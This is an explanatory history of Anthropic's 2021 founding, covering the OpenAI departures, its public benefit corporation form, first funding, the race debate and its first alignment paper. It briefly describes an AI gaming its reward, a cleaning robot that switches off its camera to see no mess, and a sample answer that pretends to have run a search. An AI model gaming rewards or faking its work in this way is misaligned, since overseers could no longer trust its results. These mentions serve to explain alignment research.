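# The founding of Anthropic in 2021: the departures from OpenAI, the public benefit corporation and the first research

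## Why a group of senior staff left OpenAI in 2020 and early 2021

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for its Claude models. Seven former colleagues from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Dario Amodei has since been its chief executive and his sister Daniela its president. The founders are usually said to have left because they thought OpenAI took the dangers of powerful AI too lightly, and much evidence supports this. There is also evidence of a long quarrel over rank and credit, and over whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told people the truth.

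### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk as its main funder and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Fortune (2023) described it as "explicitly dedicated to democratizing the benefits from advanced A.I." Its aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the work that people do. This research needed enormous computing power, which donations could not pay for. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

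By 2020 OpenAI's most prominent work was on language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then write text themselves. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Like most language models since, it was a transformer, a network design from 2017 that processes each word using information from the words before it. Soon after introducing GPT-3, OpenAI began selling access to it through an API, which lets outside software send text to the model and get text back. In its end-of-year update, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product.

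### What the founders had worked on

Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, came to OpenAI from Google in mid-2016 and rose to vice president of research. He, Chris Olah and four co-authors had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. The paper was an early attempt to turn alignment, the work of making an AI system do what people intend and value, into problems that engineers could run experiments on. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.

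Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's judgments of which of its outputs are better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Amodei, Tom Brown and three others, showed that this could work. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one they liked more. A second network learned to predict their choices and used its predictions to score the robot, which then practised to raise its score. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip, which is hard to define in code. Brown, an engineer, later became the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

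Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish, another physicist, were the first two authors of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from January 2020. Scaling laws are regularities by which a model's prediction error falls predictably as model size, data and computing power grow. For size, with data and computing power in ample supply, they found

L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076

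where L is the error, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters cuts the error by about 5 percent, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by about 16 percent. The gains are small for the money, but they are steady, so a laboratory could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it.

Olah led OpenAI's work on interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a trained network and why it produces the outputs it does. In the Circuits articles of 2020, Olah's team examined the parts of an image-recognition network and traced, for example, how detectors for wheels and windows feed into a detector for cars. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, was policy director. Daniela Amodei had come from the payments company Stripe. At OpenAI she managed engineers, recruited staff and for a time co-led the language project.

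### The quarrels, 2016 to 2020

Most of the detail about the split comes from interviews that reporters published years later. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), treats it mainly as a dispute about safety. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a 2026 article that also ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Kevin Roose published a long account in *The Atlantic* on 29 September 2026, drawn from his work on a book called *The AGI Chronicles*. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of that account, Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs. Another summary, 龙玥's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, differs from 量子位's on one important point. By 2026 the companies were rivals preparing to go public, so few of the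 people talking to reporters by then were disinterested.

Hagey and Jin begin their account in early 2016, at a San Francisco group house where Dario and Daniela Amodei lived with Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's from Stripe, argued there that AI developers had a duty to warn the whole American public about what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky thought developers should tell the government first. The argument was friendly, and Brockman only later saw it as the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

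The first serious breach was over fundraising in 2017, when Musk was pulling back and OpenAI needed another source of money. That autumn an adviser Amodei had hired gave the leadership a presentation on OpenAI as a coordinator among AI companies and, eventually, between them and the US government. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman took from it the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea close to treason and considered quitting.

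According to Roose, who relies on five people who knew of the plan, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an auction among the great powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology from a private company, so OpenAI might as well get the money first. 龙玥 quotes a December 2017 email in which Amodei told the two men and other executives that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central charge, telling *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The email is the best evidence here because it dates from the time, though it shows how Amodei understood the plan and doesn't quite prove what Brockman and Sutskever meant. Microsoft's arrival ended the search for government money.

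Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took over the leadership. Staff morale was poor. Brockman and Sutskever had listed every employee's contributions at Musk's request, and between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff had then lost their jobs, including a future Anthropic founder. Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman mentioned in a meeting soon afterwards that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did the job badly. Amodei felt that this contradicted Altman's promise to him.

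A similar complaint arose over the Microsoft deal. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. In practice that would probably mean letting the other project buy OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no power to block a sale. He did not get the guarantee, and the two summaries of Roose differ on what happened. In 龙玥's version, Altman reported that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei believed that Altman had either given way or never asked, and had then lied about it. In 量子位's version, Altman promised to handle the matter, failed to get the guarantee into the contract and left Amodei with the impression that the two sides had discussed it. Altman says he does not remember the dispute. Hao also lists a lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal among Amodei's grievances.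 In all three accounts, the complaint is that Altman misdescribed a negotiation that Amodei could not see, and none of them quotes a document that would settle it.

The dispute over the language models was more personal. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, did not want him involved, but Altman lobbied for him. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Dario then told a staff meeting, among other objections, that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. According to Hagey and Jin, this mortified Radford. Brockman did not join the project.

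In November 2019, Altman tried to ease tensions by making Dario Amodei a vice president who reported directly to him and promising him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He also told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on." A few months later, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him so, but when Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, Altman denied having said it, and the siblings started shouting.

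By March 2020 relations among the executives were bad enough that Altman asked them to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. He had shown Altman the review beforehand, and Altman had called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw it.

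### The negotiation and the exit

Amodei had considered leaving for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019, and Kaplan had asked him why he did not start his own company. In 2020 the seven set up a private Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

Amodei then gave Altman his conditions for staying. In Roose's account, the crucial one was that the safety team could veto new product releases. 龙玥 adds that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. Hagey and Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* write that Altman visited Amodei's house, where Amodei said he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. The demands for a veto and for direct access to the board are compatible, and both would have taken decisions away from Altman. In his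 last weeks, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good.

The founders called the talks that followed "the Divorce". Daniela Amodei led them, with lawyers. The terms, according to 龙玥, let the departing staff recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks if they promised not to poach anyone for the following year. They could also take some internal research documents. Both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public, which may help explain why so much of this story came out only years later.

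Altman opened an all-staff video call in December 2020 with research news, then handed over to Amodei, who said that he and six others were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then removed the seven from the call, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops remotely.

The public did not learn of this friction at the time. In a post on 29 December, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well and called safety a company-wide priority. The post also quoted Amodei thanking Altman at the staff meeting and saying that both sides shared the goal of safe AGI. OpenAI also announced that Mira Murati, one of its executives, would lead research, product and partnerships.

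### How many people left

Anthropic's founders are usually listed as seven people: the two Amodeis, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Roose counts seven people on the call, and The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) gives the same figure. Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper, joined Anthropic at its start, and interviewers often introduce him as a co-founder, but he is not on that list.

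More people left than the seven founders. Hagey and Jin write that the Amodeis and "nearly a dozen" other employees left, which makes about thirteen; other accounts say eleven. The counts vary partly because people did not all leave at once. LinkedIn profiles put Daniela Amodei's departure in December 2020, Nicholas Joseph's in January and Amanda Askell's in February, which is consistent with recruiting over several weeks. Some people who quit that winter had other plans, including Christiano, who set up a separate alignment research organisation, and Jacob Jackson, who left to build a search engine for images. The evidence allows little more precision than seven founders in December and a total of between eleven and thirteen people by the end of February.

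### The competing explanations

According to Hao, Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's other executives fundamentally disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. The 2017 email supports this, as does a 2019 email, described by 量子位, in which Amodei warned colleagues that commercial pressure might later override OpenAI's progress on safety. He had nothing obvious to gain by writing that at the time. But both sides wanted to build powerful models. In 2017 Amodei had argued in a 26-page internal paper that machine intelligence is largely a matter of scale, and his team then built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao points out that scaling laws and learning from human feedback both began as safety projects and later brought OpenAI much of its commercial success.

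Distrust of Altman is the explanation supported by the most incidents. Amodei kept notes of occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. One concerned the private test of GPT-3. Altman sent him a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by Amodei and Sutskever for a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" in the memos. Amodei's notes are his own record of his grievances, and Altman's only reported answer about the Microsoft clause is that he does not remember. The conference-room scene is harder to dismiss because four people were present. Amodei's account also gets some support from Sutskever, who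 had been on the other side of several of these disputes but later compiled a similar file.

The weakest explanation is that the founders objected to selling AI at all. Roose reports that Amodei disliked the turn to business, and there were rows about customers. In 2020 Altman proposed giving the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3, and Clark stopped it. But on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei said it was false that the founders had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation. He had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself, and he said the dispute was about how to do it. By then he was running a company with products to sell, which gave him a reason to deny opposing commercialisation. Still, his account fits his reported request in 2020 for a veto over releases rather than an end to them.

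Hagey and Jin cite power and credit, alongside safety, as reasons for the departures. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role. He resented Brockman going on a podcast to discuss the charter, to which Amodei felt he had contributed more, and was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were to meet Barack Obama without him. Some people at OpenAI describe both Amodei siblings as hungry for power and skilled at presenting this as virtue. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally right, "because safety", and that this infuriated everyone outside the safety group. But The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that Hagey also found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation.

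The final demands are consistent with either motive. Someone who believed that AGI could be catastrophic and that Altman could not be trusted with it would ask for a veto and a direct line to the board, but so would someone who wanted Altman's job. The earlier episodes are better evidence. Keeping Brockman off the language project looks like a struggle over control, since nothing reported connects it with safety. The objection to selling AGI to governments came years before the worst fights over credit, and Amodei nearly lost a job he wanted because of it. Both motives were therefore real, and the concern about safety came too early to have been an excuse invented for the exit.

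## The company's legal form, first funding and stated plan, and how outsiders reacted

A few hours after OpenAI cut them off, the seven founders held a video call and drank a toast. According to 龙玥's summary of Roose, they had no computers, no chips for training models, no data and no settled name. They first meant to call the company Sparrow Systems and later chose Anthropic.

The founders incorporated the company in Delaware, as most large American companies do. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) cites public records showing that it registered in California on 3 February 2021. A Delaware company must exist before it can register in California, so the founders had incorporated Anthropic by then, within about two months of resigning. Some accounts, including the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic, date the founding to May 2021, when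 the founders announced the company. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its followers came to see AI as one of the gravest risks.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Lawyers disagree about how far those directors may put other interests ahead of the shareholders', but the law clearly permits a PBC's directors to do so.

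The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document often called a charter. It defines a benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The benefit can be artistic, religious, medical or technological.

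The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit when running the company. The law does not set weights for these. A director satisfies the duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A court would therefore consider whether the decision was beyond reason, not whether it struck the right balance. An AI company's board would probably satisfy the duty if it delayed a model for a year because of a safety worry, and might also satisfy it if it released the model despite the worry.

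At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on its progress. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen for measuring them, the facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it.

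Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balance. The directors owe the public no legal duty on account of the benefit, even if it is meant for all of humanity. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. That greatly lowered the threshold when Anthropic went public in November 2026, since 2 percent of a company worth about $1 trillion would be $20 billion. In 2021 probably only the founders and the larger investors could have met the threshold.

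A PBC can also give up its status fairly easily. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but by 2020 that section was gone. Since then, a PBC has been able to drop its public purpose by the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, unless its own charter sets a stricter requirement.

The form does have some practical effect. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if the directors had distrusted Musk as an owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Had Twitter been a PBC, they could have taken their distrust into account. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article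 that the real test comes when the public benefit starts to cost money. The statute doesn't require a board to give up any particular amount of money for that benefit.

Anthropic conceded much of this in a later post on its governance. It wrote that the form made it legal for directors to weigh the public interest, but did not make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to consider that interest. OpenAI has since also become a PBC, so the form no longer distinguishes the two companies.

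### The wording of the purpose, and the later trust

Anthropic has changed the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) compared copies that Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' governance, had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the 2021 version, Anthropic's purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." In every later version up to 2024, the statement ends "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, uses nearly the same wording as these later versions.

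The statute lists "cultural" and "technological" among the possible benefits, so the first wording may have been a lawyer's safe choice. The later wording is closer to the founders' worry about catastrophe, since a lasting disaster could outweigh many years of cultural and technological improvement. The change probably made little difference to what the directors could do. Neither version contains the word "safety" or limits what the company may build. Both treat developing advanced AI as part of the public benefit, so a board could defend training a stronger model as serving the purpose.

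The founders planned a further check, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the 2021 investment documents, but it was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic revised the design in the meantime, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold a special class of shares that let them elect one of five directors at first, and eventually three. In 2021, however, no independent body had a say in who sat on the board.

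The founders still have a good deal of power. According to the prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

### The first $124 million

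Anthropic introduced itself to the public on 28 May 2021 by announcing that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). This was its Series A, a company's first large round of investment in exchange for shares. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round. He had also co-founded two organisations concerned with threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

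Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation that Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, helped run. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was a nonprofit that made grants to reduce the risks of new technologies. Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and James McClave came from the software and statistics firm Infotech. Anthropic did not name the other investors.

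At least three of the five named investors had already given money to reduce the dangers of AI or of new technology in general, and none of the five was a venture capital firm. Investors like these were less likely than most to demand early revenue, which suited a company that wanted to do research first. But they were still buying shares and would profit if Anthropic grew.

The sum was about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. Anthropic did not announce a valuation and unofficial figures conflict, so the investors' share of the company is uncertain.

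### The plan

Dario Amodei had sketched the company in the memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, which contrasted "market" companies with "public-good" ones. The public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. According to Hagey and Jin's article in To Vima, he thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. It is unclear whether he meant shares of money, staff or effort. He was not proposing a charity, though, and the memo supports his later statement that he had never opposed selling AI as such.

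In its launch statement, Anthropic set the goal of large-scale AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust." People can direct a steerable system and can find out why an interpretable one produces its outputs. A robust system keeps working properly in unfamiliar conditions or when someone tries to make it fail. Anthropic planned to make large models more reliable, to develop tools for understanding them, and to build human feedback more closely into how it trained and used them. These plans largely continued the founders' work at OpenAI. In a job advertisement quoted by AI Business, Anthropic said its staff would work as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" rather than on smaller puzzles.

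Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term", but did not say for how long. He also said Anthropic wanted to make its systems more capable and general, then deploy them in ways that would benefit people. A careful reader in May 2021 could infer that products would probably follow.

Much of the plan rests on the argument that safety research needs large models. Some abilities, and the faults that come with them, are weak or absent in small models. GPT-3, for instance, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, while smaller versions were much worse at this. Researchers need such a model to study how it misbehaves or to test whether a remedy works on it. In 2021 outsiders could send text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API but could not examine the network itself. Researchers who wanted to look inside a model of that size more or less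 had to train their own, which was very expensive.

Anthropic later wrote, in its post on governance, that effective safety research depended on building frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day, and that commercial success greatly helped to pay for them. Morley and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. In its 2021 launch statement, Anthropic had asked for money for "computationally-intensive research" but had not mentioned customers.

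The argument is strongest for testing methods such as human feedback, whose value depends on how capable the model already is. It applies less to the early interpretability work, because one of the company's two papers of December 2021 dealt with transformers far smaller than GPT-3. Research that needs a large model also does not necessarily need the largest one. A laboratory could stay a year or two behind the leaders and still find plenty of dangerous behaviour to study, although it might then discover a new problem only after another company had released a model with that problem.

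According to 龙玥, Amodei imagined a safety laboratory of about 50 people in a 2021 vision document and estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. The two numbers are hard to reconcile with a modest research institute. To build AGI itself, Anthropic would need about 80 times what it raised in its first round, and investors were unlikely to provide that much without expecting something to sell. A small staff was plausible in 2021, since most of the money would go to computing power.

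Both figures turned out far too low. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

### First reactions

Outsiders first reacted to the departures without knowing what the new company would be. After OpenAI's announcement in December 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum for many people concerned about AI risk, discussed the news in a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. One commenter, seeing that Olah and Clark were leaving too, thought it more likely than before that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous on balance. The commenter was mainly unsure what would happen to Paul Christiano and his team.

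Another commenter then reported that Christiano had also left. The first commenter wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI and whether it would affect the company's work towards AGI. Someone answered that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. OpenAI was therefore continuing its alignment research, though it had lost many of the people who had built it up.

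The commenters were a few people on one forum who knew little beyond the names of those leaving. OpenAI's post had given no reasons, and the two sides had agreed not to criticise each other publicly. Even so, the commenters saw the departures as reflecting badly on OpenAI. Nobody in the exchange argued that the leavers should have stayed to keep some influence, or objected to a new laboratory. A later visitor reported, simply as news, that about 90 percent of the people under discussion now worked at Anthropic.

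The Financial Times, Vox and TechCrunch all covered the launch in May. AI Business reported it on 2 June as a "schism" and was harsher about OpenAI, which it called "something of a Microsoft vassal", than about Anthropic. It counted at least eleven people who had moved from OpenAI and found only one publicly listed employee, Andrew Jones, who had not worked there. It was also sceptical about the company's legal form, pointing out that a Delaware PBC reports on its own good works every other year without an audit, whereas a California public benefit corporation could not pay out profits to anyone.

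Some people in business weren't worried about the company because they didn't expect it to achieve much. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) recalls being slow to take it seriously. OpenAI had seemed more interested in avoiding the end of the world than in releasing a product, and the group that left was supposedly even more cautious and less commercial. Hobart was writing five years later, but this recollection fits what OpenAI predicted when it announced the departures.

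### Whether another careful laboratory makes a race worse

Before Anthropic existed, people were already asking whether safety-minded developers might do harm. In an August 2020 post that linked to the LessWrong thread, someone asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The same question applied to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had set up to build large models.

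The worry is that AI companies may all go faster than any of them thinks wise, even if everyone involved is sincere. A laboratory that wants to study the most capable models has to train them, which requires money from investors and later from customers. Its rivals then have one more competitor to beat and less time for testing. Each company can say, perhaps truthfully, that if it stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. OpenAI's shift from donations to Microsoft's money made the worry somewhat more credible.

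The founders reply with the idea of a "race to the top". They argue that if a company shows it can be careful and still succeed, customers, staff and governments will press its rivals to adopt the same precautions. Anthropic has argued that it can have this influence only if it is technically and commercially viable. A small institute that published good advice would be easier to ignore.

Both sides agree that Anthropic's plan requires it to build frontier models, but they disagree about whether the benefits of other companies copying its precautions outweigh the time lost to extra competition. The answer depends largely on how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google would have built the same systems at the same speed, a careful competitor adds little risk and may do some good. If Anthropic brought those systems forward by even a year, it would have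 to improve everyone's safety practices considerably to make up for that.

Anthropic sold nothing in 2021, so the events of that year can't settle whether the worry was justified, but later evidence gives it some support. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) said that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. According to 龙玥, people at OpenAI privately accuse the Amodeis of hypocrisy for warning about AI while speeding up the race, though OpenAI's staff are not neutral. Daniela Amodei herself told Roose that the company wonders whether it could accidentally make things worse, and whether it understands safety as well as it thinks.

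By the time of the share offering in November 2026, some of Anthropic's old allies had turned against it. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on its first day of trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more powerful ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety, was among them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." In response, a spokesperson again cited the race to the top and said the company remained true to its vision.

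The records of 2021 only partly support critics who say that Anthropic has betrayed its founding principles. The company has outgrown the laboratory of 50 people that Amodei imagined, and probably no longer devotes three-quarters of its work to the public good in his sense. But the founders did not plan a pure research institute. They said from the start that they would build and deploy more capable systems, and they expected AGI to cost billions.

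The prospectus gives the critics a better argument. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic is willing to slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that could hurt the business, and Mowshowitz thinks this one understates what the company would give up for safety. Still, the people who worried about a race had predicted that a company would behave this way, refusing to slow down unless its competitors did.

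## The first alignment paper: a helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Anthropic published its first research paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, on 1 December 2021. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the first author, and six of the seven founders were co-authors. The experiments were simple, and the team presented them as early work, but the paper gave the company a working definition of an aligned assistant and several tools that it kept using.

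### The case for a general assistant

Earlier alignment experiments had usually dealt with one task at a time, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip or a language model to summarise posts. Askell and colleagues wanted to work on an assistant that would take any request a person could type. Such an assistant is a good test bed because it can fail in many ways, and people can find those failures by trying whatever they like on it. Researchers can also compare remedies on the same system and see whether a cheap one works as well as human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect.

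Some of the researchers most worried about AI think aligning a very capable system will be a different kind of problem from aligning a present-day one. Askell's team shared this concern but thought they should start by aligning a model at the current level of ability. If they succeeded, they could study how the result changed as models grew, and try to break it. If they and others kept failing, the failures would show which parts of the problem were hardest and would be a good argument for caution in building larger models. This plan, like the strategy Anthropic announced at its launch, required the company to train its own large models.

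### The definition and its conflicts

The team called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH for short. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, wastes no words and asks for any details it needs. It also redirects badly conceived requests. If someone wants to build a website in assembly language, which programmers use to control a processor almost directly, the assistant should suggest an easier way.

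An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true about 80 percent of the time. It must also be honest about its own abilities and knowledge. Askell's team added that imitating the answers of a humble and honest expert would not be enough, because a model that copies an expert's "I'm not sure" may not be describing its own knowledge.

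A harmless assistant does not insult or discriminate against people, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. It takes particular care with advice that could have serious consequences.

The team admitted that these qualities can conflict. Their definition of helpfulness resolves the most obvious conflict by excluding harmful tasks, so the assistant should refuse to help someone build a bomb. They offered no formula for harder cases, such as when a truthful answer would hurt the person who asked, or when helping one person would slightly harm another. They called all three criteria at least somewhat subjective, accepted that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures, and held whoever deploys an assistant responsible for how alignment is defined.

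Apart from honesty about the model's own state, the definition is about behaviour. Outsiders can observe behaviour, so researchers could start measuring it at once. But a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons would also meet the definition.

### Fourteen conversations

The first experiment needed no training. The team wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a person and a polite, accurate and helpful assistant. They placed these before the user's text as a prompt, the text that a language model continues. A model that has just processed 14 of these conversations will probably continue a fifteenth in the same way. In one of the 14, a person asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996. The assistant first recommends looking it up, then gives what it can recall and asks the person to check it.

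The team tried this on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3.

To test the models, the researchers wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. In one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The better answer admits ignorance and suggests a search. The worse one pretends to have done the search and gives a fluent account containing errors, such as a total of 270 electors, which is actually the number needed to win. The researchers then calculated which answer the model favoured. They could not simply compare the probabilities of the two texts, because every extra word makes a text less probable and the shorter answer would have an advantage. They used

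I(a, q) = log [P(a|q) / P(a)]

where P(a|q) is the probability the model gives to answer a after question q, and P(a) is the probability it gives to the same answer without the question. The score therefore measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

Larger models did better on these comparisons even without the prompt, and the prompt helped large models more than small ones. It also made the models produce less toxic text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the unprompted models got worse as they grew, because larger models are better at reproducing the false things people often write. With the prompt, larger models did better than smaller ones. When people chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn, they tended to prefer the larger models.

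### Building the prompt into the model

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up much of the text that the model can process at one time, and the computer has to process it again for every conversation. The team got rid of it with a method they called context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL(p_0(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt and X is any text that might follow it. The original model, with the prompt in front of it, gives that text the probability p_0(X|C). The new model gives it the probability p_θ(X) with no prompt, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

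D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose only two next words are possible. The prompted model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the new model also gives 0.8 and 0.2. In practice, the team ran the prompted model over a large body of text, stored its 50 most probable next words at each step and trained the new model to match them.

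Distillation teaches the model to respond to other text as though it had just processed the 14 conversations. Training directly on them would instead have taught it to produce more text like them, perhaps on the same subjects. The distilled models scored about as well as the prompted ones.

### The alignment tax

Aligning a model can make it less capable, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax". A high tax would give companies a commercial reason to leave their models unaligned, so the team measured it.

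The researchers gave programming tasks to models that had been further trained on code. The prompt made small models much worse at these tasks but made the largest slightly better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, by roughly the same amount for models of every size, so the loss mattered less as overall accuracy rose. For a large model, the tax was close to zero. But a prompt is a very light intervention, and heavier training might have reduced performance more.

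### Learning what people prefer

The rest of the paper is about how best to teach a model the difference between good and bad text. In imitation learning, the model trains only on the good examples. The researchers then check whether it gives good texts a higher probability than bad ones. The alternative is a preference model, which gives each text a score and trains on pairs of texts, one better than the other. The training loss for a pair is

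L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

where r_good and r_bad are the scores. If the scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the good answer is ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if the bad answer is ahead by 1, it rises to 1.31. Only the gap counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

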